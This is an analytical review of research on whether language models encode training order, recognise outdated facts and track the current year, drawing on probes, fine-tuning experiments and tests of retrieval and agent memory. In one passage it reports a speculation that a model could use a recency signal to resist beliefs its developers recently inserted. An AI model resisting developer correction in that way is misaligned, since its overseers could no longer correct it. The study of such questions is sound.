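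In more than 40 models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, with between 1 and 12 billion weights, examples that came later in training tended to be more probable. In all but six cases, a correlation that strong would arise by chance at most about once in 100 million times. The trend shows only over many examples, because the probability of any single text is noisy. The paper's title refers to a palimpsest, a parchment on which newer writing covers older writing without quite erasing it.

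How well a trained model remembers a batch of training text also depends on the optimiser, the procedure that uses gradients to update the weights. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026) report that they can predict this retention in advance from the optimiser's settings. So a network that represents how familiar a text is will also roughly represent when it was trained on that text, even if it has no separate record of time.

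A forum post, *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, proposes one way a probe could tell recently learned aliases from older ones. In the same Llama model, a linear function of the activations at a token explains much of the variation in the logit the model gave that token just before reading it (R² is above 0.6 in the second half of the network, except at the last layer). If recently learned aliases are easier to predict, that alone will make the activations at the end of an alias differ, and a probe can detect the difference.

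Krasheninnikov and colleagues had tested several explanations of this sort. They grouped a probe's training examples into bins by a set of statistics, then discarded examples until each bin held equal numbers from an early and a late stage. A probe trained on the remaining examples gains nothing by relying on those statistics. Because having less data also hurts a probe, they compared this probe with one trained on a random sample of the same size.

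They balanced six statistics describing the activations, such as their overall size, and seven describing the logits, such as how evenly the model spread its probability. In each case, balancing lowered accuracy more than random discarding did at only two of the last ten tokens. Balancing the probabilities of the preceding tokens, which bears directly on the forum post's proposal, made almost no difference at most positions. Balancing the measures of the model's uncertainty over its next few words lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions, but accuracy stayed well above chance.

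This is good evidence against the simplest explanations but is less decisive against familiarity. The researchers balanced the examples used to fit the probes but tested every probe on the same unbalanced set, so a direction that partly overlapped with familiarity could still have helped. They name training loss among the explanations they exclude, but the statistics they list describe the test question and what the model would write after it. They do not list the probability of the facts the model had learned about sjdhf, which one would want to hold equal.

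The mixed stage is better evidence that something besides familiarity is involved. After 30 shared passes, the model should have known all six groups about equally well, yet their order was still detectable. But the signal was much weaker, supporting 63% accuracy rather than the original 90%, so familiarity could have accounted for most of the original signal.

The parallel lines from separate runs also suggest that the direction tracks familiarity. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the lines are parallel because the direction already existed in the pretrained model. Remembering training order would help with prediction if documents on one topic tended to come close together. But developers usually shuffle pretraining text, which the researchers concede makes this explanation less plausible. A record of how familiar a name is would be useful even with shuffled text, because it bears on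 how confident the next prediction should be. Fine-tuning in stages may have spread the six groups out along a direction that already recorded familiarity.

### What order does to the weights

Training order leaves some trace even in a single pair of training steps, and the mathematics is short. Let g_A and g_B be the slopes of the loss on two texts, A and B, let H_A and H_B describe how those slopes change when the weights change, and let η be the learning rate. A step on A moves the weights by −ηg_A, and this changes the slope for B by −ηH_B g_A. The step on B then uses the changed slope, so the final weights contain an extra η²H_B g_A. Training on B first gives an extra η²H_A g_B instead. If θ_AB and θ_BA are the final weights for the two orders, then for small steps

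θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Suppose sentence A names Scholz as chancellor, sentence B names Merz, and the model's only adjustable number is the log-odds of "Merz", with x the corresponding probability. The slopes of the two losses are x and x − 1, and both change at the rate x(1 − x), so the difference between the two training orders is η²x(1 − x). With x = 0.5 and a learning rate η of 0.1, training on Merz last leaves his log-odds 0.0025 higher than training on him first. The trace of the order is a difference in familiarity here because one number has to store both, but a network with billions of weights has room to store them separately.

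*Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) tested the formula on four models with 1 to 8 billion weights, using pairs of text sources such as code and news. When two copies of a model were trained in opposite orders, with one step on each source, the formula correctly identified which copy had which order in 66 of 72 cases. When only one copy was available, the method was right 77.8% of the time for one model and no better than chance for the other three.

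The trace also faded fast. After 4, 8 and 16 further steps on other text, a median of 27%, 14% and 7% remained. This is compatible with the signal that lasted through 30 mixed passes, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues refitted their probes at every checkpoint and could follow a signal that had moved, while Sweeney measured against the original direction. Sweeney's result isn't a replication of theirs, though. The calculation needs both text sources and is made from outside the model, so it doesn't show that the model could tell which source came first.

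### Placing a person and placing a fact

The main limitation of this result for superseded facts is that the six groups contained different people. The activations at "sjdhf" indicate when the model was trained on text about sjdhf. But Germany is the subject of both the Scholz sentences and the Merz sentences, so a record attached to the subject would be the same for both.

A model needs a record of when it learned a particular fact to mark that fact as superseded. One experiment in *Fresh in memory* comes closer to testing this. The researchers trained a model in two stages that covered the same people but used different questions. The model might learn when someone was born in the first stage and what that person did in the second. Probes identified the stage in which a question about a person had appeared with only about 60% accuracy, even though the model had trained on those exact questions,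 and the signal vanished after mixed training. So the model kept a fairly durable trace of when it had encountered a person, but only a faint one of when it had learned a particular fact about them.

Even these questions did not contradict one another. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest testing contradictory statements in different training stages as future work, and nobody appears to have published that test as of October 2026. The replications so far are by the same team and use the same design. An earlier workshop paper, *Language models’ activations linearly encode training-order recency*, reported about the same accuracies for two groups of people and described similar experiments with three and six groups.

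The missing test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could teach a model in one stage that sjdhf was a queen and in the next that sjdhf was a painter, then fit a probe to the activations at the end of each statement to predict which was taught later. For half the people, the painter version would come first, so that the probe couldn't rely on the words. Some of the earlier versions would also get many more training passes than the later ones. If the probe picked the version with more passes, it would be detecting familiarity. If it still picked the later version, the model would have a record of the order in which it learned individual facts.

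### When the latest lesson is not the latest news

Even a perfect record of training order would be misleading about dates whenever that order isn't chronological, as with the model fine-tuned on the old newspaper archive. Developers also choose which text comes late in training for reasons unrelated to dates. Bergsma and colleagues note that developers now commonly finish pretraining with a phase of selected high-quality text. In such a model, a signal for late learning would partly mark text that the developers judged to be good, whatever year it described.

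It is also unclear how a model should use the signal. Krasheninnikov and colleagues speculate that a model might use it to detect and resist beliefs that developers had recently inserted. But when a fact has really changed, such as who is chancellor, the newer fact should override the older one. Training order alone does not distinguish these cases, so a model would have to learn from something else which response is right.

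There is no evidence yet that ordinary answers depend on the signal. *Fresh in memory* reports no intervention on the recency axis like the one Marks and Tegmark made on their truth direction, so the last of the five tests, whether the model uses the signal, remains open.

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes cases in which an open model can produce the newer version of a real fact but gives the outdated one by default. Putting a date in front of the question recovered the newer version in 61% to 81% of these cases. Storing the newer version is therefore not enough to make a model give it by default. These cases are weak evidence about training order, because pretraining text is shuffled and the newer version may not have come later.

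*Engram Injection* directly tests rival versions of a fact, using an explicit clock instead of training order. It stored changing facts in LoRA updates, supplied the current time, and asked the same question before and after each change. For all 62 pairs of questions, the interval between update and question was one left out of training. Neither of the two clock designs got any pair right, while putting the full dated history in the prompt gave 59 correct pairs. The clock-dependent edits on CounterFact had mostly succeeded, so the difficulty seems to be choosing the right fact and the right version of it at the same time.

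## Whether a model can tell that a fact has gone out of date

A record of training order could help only with changes that the training text reports. Many facts change after a language model's cutoff, so nothing in its data contradicts the old answer. Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe to detect such changes and report that it works very well. They conclude that models encode whether their knowledge is likely to be out of date. Since the training data doesn't include these changes, the probe must be detecting something other than the change itself.

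### A probe for changes after the cutoff

The researchers built 3,511 questions from Wikidata's dated lists of heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners, each about one post in one year. They put the questions to six chat models with 2 to 9 billion weights and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. A question counts as drifted for a model if the correct answer is someone who took over after that model's cutoff.

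They then sorted the models' answers into five main categories. The table shows how their rule applies to the German chancellorship for a model with a September 2022 cutoff.

| Category | Right holder took office | The model names | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable-correct | Before the cutoff | The right holder | Scholz for 2023 |
| Anachronism | Before the cutoff | Someone who left before the cutoff | Merkel for 2023 |
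| Stale recall | After the cutoff | Someone who left before the cutoff | Merkel for 2026 |
| Obsolete-current | After the cutoff | The holder at the cutoff | Scholz for 2026 |
| Confabulation | After the cutoff | Nobody on the list | Söder for 2026 |

This rule uses "stale recall" differently from its usual meaning, which is an answer that was right when the data was collected. Under the usual meaning, answering Scholz for 2026 would be stale recall, but the rule classifies it as "obsolete-current". It applies "stale recall" to Merkel, whose term had already ended by the cutoff.

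The probe gives each question a drift score. Elbadry and colleagues evaluate the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen drifted question scores higher than a randomly chosen stable one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

A question about 2015 cannot have drifted for any of these models, so a probe could score well by detecting only the year. To limit this, the researchers tested the probes only on questions about years after the cutoff, and on posts they had not used to fit the probes. The scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.95 and averaged 0.89, though the paper's abstract gives a lower range of 0.80 to 0.93. Methods based on the model's confidence, or on the correctness or consistency of its answers, averaged at most 0.57.

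A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is stale. About 31% of the stale answers were more confident than the median correct answer, and flagging answers above the 80th percentile of uncertainty would have missed 55% of the stale ones.

### What the low scores of other methods mean

For most of the drifted questions, the models confabulated instead of giving an outdated answer. Confabulations made up 864 of Llama 2's 1,219 answers in the three drifted categories, and 226 of Qwen 2.5's 263. Only the larger Gemma 2 model came close to an even split between confabulations and other answers. The probe's high scores therefore come largely from questions for which the model named nobody who had ever held the post.

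The models also got most of the stable questions wrong, answering between 8% and 24% correctly by the paper's counts over all years. If the proportions are similar for the later years used in the test, a method that detects wrong answers can do little to tell the two kinds of question apart, because most answers to both are wrong. Its low AUROC then shows that finding errors is a different task from finding drift, but not that the model has a hidden record of what has changed.

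Elbadry and colleagues also found that the drift probe's direction is almost perpendicular to those of the correctness and uncertainty probes. This is only weak evidence that the three properties are unrelated, because the correctness and uncertainty probes were also nearly perpendicular to each other, yet a simpler method, which takes differences between group averages, gave strongly opposed directions for those two properties.

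A better test was to remove ten directions associated with uncertainty from the activations and refit the drift probe. Its AUROC changed by at most 0.007, so the signal is probably not the model's confidence in another form, but the test doesn't show what it is.

### Predicting a change without knowing about it

Some posts change hands more often than others, and every post is more likely to have changed hands after three years than after one. A model can learn the first pattern from ordinary text, and it needs only the year in the question to use the second. The year still helps predict the label when the test is restricted to years after the cutoff. A post's label can only switch from stable to drifted as the year advances, so later years contain more drifted questions.

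A small calculation with invented numbers shows how far this could go. If holders leave a post at a constant rate of h per year, the chance that at least one change has happened within d years of the cutoff is

1 − exp(−hd)

Suppose that coaches leave at a rate of 0.5 a year and owners at 0.05, and that the test asks equally often about each, one year and three years after the cutoff. The chance of a change is 39% after one year and 78% after three for coaches, and 5% and 14% for owners. Ranking the questions by these probabilities, with no information about any particular coach or owner, gives an AUROC of 0.84, about the same as the probes achieved on Qwen 2.5 and the two Gemma models.

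A model can do better than this if it has also learned how long the current holder has served, when the next election is due, or that a club's coach was already under pressure.

The scores for the individual models fit this explanation. Llama 2 has the earliest cutoff, so its test questions cover the longest span of later years, and its probe scored highest. The three models with the latest cutoffs scored lowest. But these models also had far fewer drifted questions, which would make any probe harder to fit well.

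The probe could still be useful, because an estimate that an answer has probably expired could prompt a system to look it up. Dhingra and colleagues had already found that the confidence of a model trained on dated news fell faster for the kinds of facts that had changed before. However, the paper on the probe doesn't compare it with a method that predicts drift from the type of post, the year and the holder's time in office. A probe would have to beat such a method to show that the model represents more than how long jobs last.

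### The same prompt in two models

The researchers answer this kind of objection mainly with a test on identical prompts. They chose facts that changed between the cutoffs of two models, gave both models the same question, and scored each with its own probe. The model with the earlier cutoff should get the higher score, because the fact is out of date only for that model. It scored higher with a probability of 0.975 to 0.998, depending on the pair. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the probe reads each model's own state of knowledge, since the question, the post and the year were the same.

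However, the researchers fitted a separate probe for each model, using labels that depend on that model's cutoff. The examples for Llama 2, whose cutoff is September 2022, include many questions about 2024 that count as drifted. Such questions are rare for Qwen 2.5, whose cutoff is June 2024. Both probes could be using the year in the question and still give different scores because they had learned different thresholds.

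Simple subtraction passes the test. If the score is the year in the question minus the model's cutoff year, a question about 2025 scores 3 for Llama 2 and 1 for Qwen 2.5, and Llama 2 gets the higher score on every prompt. This rule would achieve a probability of 1 without using any information from inside either model.

The experiment rules out features that both probes treat the same way, such as the obscurity of a post, but not distance from the cutoff, which differs between the models even when the prompt is identical.

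Researchers could check this with a placebo, by fitting another probe to Llama 2 with labels for a false cutoff of June 2024. The model's training data doesn't cover changes in 2023 or in 2025, so it gives the model no basis for distinguishing them. If the placebo probe separated its drifted and stable questions as well as the real one did, the signal would come from the questions and the labels. If it did much worse, there would be stronger evidence that the model has a record of what it had learned.

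### Answers that the training data had already replaced

Anachronisms are closer to the problem of superseded facts than errors about events after the training cutoff. For example, a model may name Merkel as Germany's chancellor for 2023 even though its training text reported that Scholz had succeeded her, which was enough to show that her term had ended.

The drift probe mostly classifies anachronisms the same way as correct answers. In Llama 2, its average score was −6.28 for correct answers, −5.66 for anachronisms and +4.09 for stale recalls. The model names a former holder in both anachronisms and stale recalls, so the researchers reasonably conclude that the probe isn't simply detecting former holders. But these scores also mean that the probe fails to flag an answer that had expired within the training data.

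Anachronisms scored slightly higher than correct answers in all six models, by 0.3 to 1.75. The difference could be a weak sign that the answer is out of date, or it could exist because models make more of these errors about posts that change hands often.

The same data would allow a more direct experiment. Each model produced between 130 and 545 anachronisms. A probe could try to distinguish these from correct answers and from names that never belonged to a holder of the post, with the three groups matched by type of post and year. If it succeeded, that would be evidence of the three-way distinction needed to mark a fact as superseded.

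### Removing and amplifying the signal

Elbadry and colleagues also tested whether the models use such a signal. They computed a direction by subtracting the average activations for correct answers from those for stale recalls, using only questions about heads of government. This direction differs from the one the probe found, so the experiment does not directly test the probe.

Removing the direction had little effect. It changed none of 300 answers from Llama 2 and between 4% and 9% of the answers from three other models. Either the models were not using the signal or they had the same information elsewhere.

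Adding the direction had a larger effect, but the researchers used a large vector, as long as the average activation. On stale recalls, the outdated answer's logit fell by between 1.7 and 6.5, and the current holder's rose by between 0.03 and 4.0. These changes favored the correct answer, but on questions the models had answered correctly, the same intervention lowered the right answer's logit and raised those of past holders in three of five models. The researchers conclude that the direction encodes competition between holders "rather than staleness specifically".

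Pushing in the opposite direction lowered the logits of both the outdated and the current holder. The outdated answer therefore weakened whichever way the researchers pushed, which suggests that part of the effect was general disruption.

Competition between names could still help to predict a change. Training text from before September 2022 could have included the fact that Merz led the opposition, so a model might give his name some weight when asked about a later chancellor. Posts with a strong, visible rival may well change hands sooner. But a list of plausible successors is not a record that the present holder's term has ended, and on this evidence the models hardly use even that list when they answer.

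### The year a model takes for the present

To recognise that an undated statement has expired, a model also needs some idea of what year it is. One can ask the model directly or look at which verb tense it uses with a given year, since English speakers write "In 1960 there was" but "In 2060 there will be". *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that the two methods measure different things, although they gave similar results in chat models.

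The tense test compares the probability a model gives to "was" and "were" after the words "In [year] there" with the probability it gives to "is", "are" and "will". The tense-based year is the first year for which the present and future forms are more probable than the past ones. Across 13 base models (pretrained but not trained as chatbots), this year differed from the pretraining cutoff by 10 months on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, the tense-based year was 2022 and the cutoff was December 2023.

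The tense-based year closely follows the training text. The developers of OLMo 2 trained it in two stages on different data. Between the stages, the tense-based year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. When the researchers counted how often each tense followed "In [year] there" in the data, they got 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. This is what the counting rule predicts, and it shows that a model can learn a fairly accurate boundary between past and future from next-token training, without anyone labelling it.

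A model need not store today's date to choose a verb tense that fits a given year. In OLMo 2 7B, researchers found a single direction in the activations at the year's last token that controlled the tense. Replacing the value along this direction with the value from a prompt about another year usually changed the verb to match that other year. In early layers, this also worked with values taken from numbers in sums such as "100 + 200 + 1876". The model seems to look up "past" or "future" as a property of the number, much as it looks up the capital of a country.

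Models did much worse when they had to work out the year from an event. The researchers tried prompts such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which refers to 2026. The four OLMo 2 models tested preferred the past tense even for events after their cutoff. They seem to separate past from future only when the prompt states the year.

The year a model gives when asked the current year has a different origin. The base version of OLMo 2 1B gave an average of 2011 across ten prompts, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After its developers fine-tuned it to follow instructions, it consistently gave 2023. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 200 added to every year in the data, and the model gave 2223. When they instead removed every example containing a number of 1,000 or more, the model still answered consistently, but with 2021. So instruction training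 makes the answer consistent, and the years in that training data largely determine which year the model gives.

### Telling a model that the year has changed

If one internal date governed both behaviours, changing it should change both. The researchers tested this with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that named a current year between 1900 and 2250. They used a version of OLMo 2 1B that they had fine-tuned with such prompts. It stated the right year for 94.6% of the 351 targets, but the tense-based year matched the target for only 1.7%, or about six, and always fell between 2019 and 2030.

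Fine-tuning on shifted years changed the stated year almost perfectly in eight models, each with a different target year. It moved the tense-based year exactly to the target only in the model with target 2029. Counting only exact matches slightly understates the method's success, since the targets 2041 and 2058 produced 2040 and 2050. But all four targets before 2020 produced 2020, and the target 2223 produced 2022.

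Even the apparent successes are doubtful. Van Adrichem and colleagues also used cross-entropy, for which lower is better, to measure how well the models' tenses matched the ideal pattern over the whole range of years. A model that gave the past and the future equal probability for every year would score 0.69 with natural logarithms. The models with targets 2029, 2041 and 2058 scored 0.81, 1.24 and 1.52, so they matched the ideal pattern less well than that model would, even though the point where their tenses cross had moved.

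Editing the model's weights most clearly separated the year it states from the year its use of tense implies. ROME, which edits one fact at a time, changed the stated year to each of eight targets, but the tense-based year stayed between 2020 and 2023. MEMIT, used to edit many pairs of years and tenses, brought the tense-based year within six years of every target, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

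These detailed results come from a model with a billion weights. When the researchers gave system prompts to larger models, Qwen 3.5 27B stated the right year every time and moved its tense-based year to the target in 53.3% of cases. No other model reached 40% on tense, and Qwen 3.5 9B scored only 1.1%. Size alone evidently does not solve the problem, but the 27B result shows that a prompt can affect tense much more than it did in the small model.

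The tense test is also limited as evidence of what a model believes. A model told that it is 1988 may still write "In 2005 there was" because those words often go together, while using the supplied date for other purposes. Stating the year may involve little more than copying it from the prompt. Neither behaviour shows whether the model would name the right chancellor for the year it was given.

### Knowing the year and naming an earlier holder

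van Adrichem and colleagues did test facts of this kind, though without changing the year. They asked OLMo 2 models about the "most recent" holder or winner in 18 recurring cases, including the German chancellor, the American president and the host of the Winter Olympics. For each question, they worked out by hand the years in which the model's answer would have been right.

The base models gave an answer that was current at their 2023 cutoff for 4% of the prompts. They named an earlier holder for 81%, and someone or something that had never held the title for the other 15%. The chat versions refused to answer 54% of the prompts and gave the current answer for 25%.

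The same two base models' use of tense placed the present in 2023 for one and 2024 for the other, which was almost correct. Yet when asked for the latest holder, they usually named someone from an earlier period. This is good evidence that a model's boundary between past and future does not determine which of several rival answers it gives.

It is less clear how many of these errors were failures to mark an old fact as expired. Five of the 18 questions were about Nobel prizes announced in October 2023, about two months before the end of the data, and the models may have been trained on too little text about the winners to recall them. The researchers did not check whether the models could give the newer answer when asked differently, for example with a date in the question.

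### Old text in new data

The training text plausibly explains the base models' preference for earlier holders. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguished the cutoff a developer reports from the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that the model matches best. A model's effective cutoff can differ from source to source.

To find them, they collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the month with the lowest perplexity is the one whose text the model predicts best.

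The RedPajama model was trained on data that included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but it best predicted article versions from around the middle of 2019. This was because more than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in the training data were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose new releases contain a lot of old material. Filters meant to remove duplicates often missed copies that differed only in small details such as spacing or citation numbers.

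Another comparison shows the effect of repetition more directly. Several models were trained on the Pile, a collection that included three copies of Wikipedia as it stood in March 2020, and their perplexity was lowest for that month. When the developers of Pythia, one of these models, trained it on a version of the Pile without the duplicates, the sharp minimum disappeared and the effective cutoff moved to an earlier date. The number of copies had helped determine which version the model matched, just as the shares of "Scholz" and "Merz" do in the counting rule.

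This delay is specific to text that people revise. For *New York Times* articles, which change little after publication, the models' perplexity began to rise in early 2020, when their web data ended. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found a similarly late boundary when testing xAI's Grok 4 on events. The model's answers stayed accurate for events from 2021 to late 2024, after which accuracy fell and refusals rose sharply. A model can therefore answer accurately about recent events and still give an older version of a fact by default.

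For newer models, the perplexity method gives dates several years earlier than the tense-based method does. For OLMo 2 7B, whose cutoff is December 2023, the perplexity method gives September 2018 and the tense-based method gives 2024. Van Adrichem and colleagues count the 2018 date as an error of more than five years, which is correct if it is an estimate of when the data ends. But an effective cutoff is supposed to show which version of a source dominates, and that date may be more useful for predicting what a model will say about a changing fact.

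### Moving the default to another year

If a model has learned several versions of a fact, fine-tuning might change which one it gives by default. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues tested this in *Set the Clock* (2024) with 20,148 questions drawn from Wikipedia tables. Each question had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. When they asked Llama 2 these questions without a date, its answers best matched the facts as of 2019, although its cutoff was September 2022.

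They then fine-tuned it on about 5,000 questions with the answers for 2022. They chose training questions for which Llama 2 could already produce something close to the right answer in at least some attempts, so that fine-tuning would mainly change which known answer it gave. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages than the training questions, and neither set mentioned the year.

Performance on the answers for 2022 improved by up to 62% relative to the original model. Fine-tuning on answers for 2010 instead made the model 2.8 times as good at giving the answers for that year. Better formatting or more practice answering questions can't explain why the training year mattered. The model must have learned something from the training answers about which period to draw on, and applied it to facts outside the fine-tuning set.

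This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that ordinary pretraining stores recency as well as overall familiarity. If the model stored only a single probability for each name, training it on examples about one set of posts would not lead it to choose answers from the same year for another set. The shared information could be simple, since people and events from the same years often appear together in text, and fine-tuning may strengthen everything associated with those years.

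Tuning a model to a particular year still falls short of marking older answers as expired. The version tuned to 2010 gave superseded answers by default, and Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the version tuned to 2022 would reject them.

The fine-tuning also worked less well near the training cutoff. Models tuned to 2021 gave that year's answers more accurately than models tuned to 2022 gave answers for 2022, and 2019 was the easiest year to tune for. Llama 2's training data covered only part of 2022, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that it represented recent years less well in general. Fine-tuning can make a model favour a newer answer it has learned, but it helps little if that answer appeared only a few times in the training data.

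In another version of the method, the researchers trained the model to name a year before each answer, using the words "Based on my latest knowledge for this question from year". The year could differ between questions, depending on how recent an answer the model could produce. This comes closer to dating a fact than a single default year does, and it would let a user see how old the information might be. But the scores measure only whether the answers were right, so they do not show whether the model gave the correct year.

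## Old and new versions side by side in the prompt

When Zhao and colleagues tuned Llama 2 to a particular year, the model had to find the right version of each fact in its weights, where no version has a visible date. A prompt containing both versions can make their order explicit by placing the new one after the old one, and it can add dates or an instruction about which version counts. A model that still gives the old answer is failing to use information in the prompt that the fact changed.

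Prompts that contain both old and new versions of a fact are also common in practice. Many systems search a collection of documents and put the results in the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks over many steps, often keep notes from earlier sessions. These documents and notes include both old and new versions. In Zeng and colleagues' guideline test, models sometimes kept old advice from the prompt in their revised answers.

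### A user who changes their mind

The cleanest comparison of current and superseded information comes from *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026), which studied eight chat models with 7 to 72 billion weights from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 2 families. For each model, Dokme and Heck built 214 pairs of conversations about booking restaurants and hotels. Both conversations in a pair mention the same two values in the same places, and only the closing cue differs. In an invented example, a user asks for Italian food and then brings up Chinese food. One conversation ends with "keep the first one", which leaves "Italian" current, and the other ends with "switch to the second", which makes it superseded.

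Dokme and Heck measured how strongly a conversation H favours the first value v₁ over the second value v₂:

z(H) = log P(v₁ | H) − log P(v₂ | H)

They then masked the mention of v₁, so that the model could not use it, and calculated the change:

Δ = z(H with the mention masked) − z(H)

A negative Δ means that the mention had been supporting its value. Averaged over the models, Δ was −14.66 when the value was current and −6.31 when it was superseded. With natural logarithms, this means that masking the mention divided the odds of "Italian" against "Chinese" by about 2.3 million in the first case and by about 550 in the second. Masking a random stretch of text of the same length had almost no effect. In all eight models, the superseded mention had some influence, but less than the current one.

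The difference between the twin conversations shows that the cue changes how much a model relies on the earlier mention. The influence that remains despite the cue is weaker evidence of a fault because, as Dokme and Heck point out, masking the only mention of a value should make that value less likely in both. A model could be almost certain of "Chinese" and still rank "Italian" well above a cuisine nobody had mentioned, much as the toy model ranked the old cure above an unrelated name.

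They also measured how much masking reduced the share of cases where the model favoured the valid value. The reduction was larger when the mention was current, by 5 to 86 percentage points depending on the model. But a model that ignored the cue and always preferred the first value would show an even larger difference, because masking would make its right answer wrong in one conversation and its wrong answer right in the other. The graded measure avoids this problem because such a model would have the same Δ in both conversations.

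Dokme and Heck also looked for a signal of which value was current. They fitted probes to the activations just before the model writes its database query and tested them on 960 similar conversations. The probes identified the current value in only 51% to 59% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Yet some models chose well. Llama 70B got both conversations right in 72% of pairs, compared with 3% for Qwen 7B, and it chose correctly in 82% of the cases that its probe got wrong. So failing to find an "expired" signal does not prove that a model can't identify the current version.

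The advantage of the new value also fades as a conversation continues. Right after an update, all eight models depended more on the new mention. Four turns later, four of them depended about equally on both mentions, and the other four depended more on the old one. Some of this shift may be harmless, because the assistant may have repeated the new value in the meantime and the model can read it there. But old mentions do cause some errors. Masking the old mention corrected 17 of the 28 queries in which Qwen 7B had searched for a superseded value, and 47 of 121 such queries for Llama 8B. Masking unrelated text corrected only 7% to 11%.

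### An outdated note in an agent's memory

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) kept the number of statements fixed, which ruled out the possibility that an old statement does harm only by making the prompt longer. They used a benchmark in which an agent's memory is a list of numbered statements. The prompt explained that a statement replaces any lower-numbered one it contradicts.

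For 74 questions, the memory contained an old and a new version of the answer. Each model answered every question twice. The first prompt contained the new version and three unrelated statements, and the second replaced one of the unrelated statements with the old version. With the first prompt, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. With the second, Qwen2.5 7B answered 33 correctly and Qwen3 14B answered 65. All 50 wrong answers gave the old value.

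When a keyword search retrieved text for all 100 benchmark questions, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 45% with 64 tokens of evidence to 32% with 512. The prompt always included the newest statement, and for the 74 questions with two versions, it also included the old one. The extra text therefore made it harder for the model to choose between versions that were already in the prompt.

The size of the effect depends on the instructions. With an earlier prompt that encouraged the answer "unknown", adding the old statement lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy on the 74 questions from 52.7% to 12.2%.

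A more serious problem is that the old values were usually true in the real world. The memory might give the capital of France as Paris and later as Harare. Paris is then the older answer, but also the one far more familiar from pretraining. Without any memory in the prompt, Qwen2.5 got none of the 74 questions right. In one case it wrote "Harare" and then added "Paris", although no statement in that prompt mentioned Paris. The old statement may therefore have caused errors mainly because it matched what the model had learned in pretraining.

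Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reversing the order or using unfamiliar names. If the models made few mistakes when Paris replaced Harare, familiarity would explain most of the result. But familiarity can't explain everything about how models handle old values in prompts, because the smaller models also often chose the wrong cuisine in the restaurant conversations, where no cuisine was truer than another.

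### Documents that used to be right

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) uses real outdated facts instead of invented false answers. It covers 317 changes in medicine, law, software and online platform rules, each with dated official sources for the old and new versions.

They first questioned 12 models about medicine without giving them any documents. All did well on changes that had been settled for years. On recent changes, accuracy ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5 7B to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. The two sets contained different questions, so the recent ones may also have been harder for other reasons.

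The main experiment then added an outdated document to questions that a model had answered correctly on its own. In four open models, this made between 17% and 91% of the answers wrong, depending on the model and the subject. These figures overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the prompt called the document "most current" and told the model to follow it over prior knowledge. With a neutral heading and no such instruction, an outdated medical document still made 37% of Qwen2.5 7B's 51 correct answers wrong, and 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's 53.

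For 50 of the changes, official sources showed exactly when the old recommendation stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues gave four models the same old document twice, changing only the stated date of the question. The document was still valid on the first date but not on the second. The table shows how much less often each model gave the old answer on the second date, as a share of all questions. A model that always switched correctly would score 1.

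| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models can apply an end date almost perfectly if the prompt states it. When the prompt contains only the dates of the document and the question, the model has to work out from its weights whether the recommendation changed in between. The first column therefore partly measures what the weights contain, and every model did badly on it.

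Part of the explanation is that the models did not know about all of the changes. Without a document, Qwen 72B gave the current answer to 196 of the 317 questions and Llama 70B to 232. They knew many of the new recommendations, but may not have known when these replaced the old ones.

Another test had two models label each recommendation as current, superseded or uncertain. Llama labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. The prompt gave the date of each source, so Llama may have based its labels largely on age. Models also sometimes labelled a document superseded or uncertain and then followed it anyway.

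### Swapping the date inside the model

Ahmed and colleagues also looked at how the date of the question affects the answer inside Qwen 72B and Llama 70B. They used 20 questions per model for which the model already preferred the right answer on both dates. They copied the model's internal state at the question date's position from the prompt with the earlier date into the prompt with the later one. This shifted the preference towards the old answer by 23.08 logits in Qwen and 7.82 in Llama. The same swap at the position of the document's own date, which was identical in both prompts, shifted it by at most 0.04.

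These large effects are not very surprising, because the swap took place at layer 0, the start of the network, and the two prompts differed only in that date. Replacing the state there is almost the same as typing the other date, which on its own changed the preference by 23.07 and 7.78 logits. The swap confirms that the answer depends on the date, which was already clear from the model's responses to the two prompts.

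The effect reached the last token of the prompt in the later layers of Qwen and the middle layers of Llama, at first mainly through attention. Ahmed and colleagues used ten questions to pick out the attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) that contributed most, then tested those heads on the other ten questions. Eight of the ten heads in Qwen and seven of the fifteen in Llama still had a significant effect.

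The same heads also helped the models compare ordinary dates and decide whether a number was above a threshold. The models therefore seem to judge whether a fact has expired by checking whether the question's date is later than the fact's end date. When the prompt supplies both dates, they can do this without a tag in the weights that marks the fact as superseded, and these experiments found no sign of such a tag.

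### Are changing facts easier to update?

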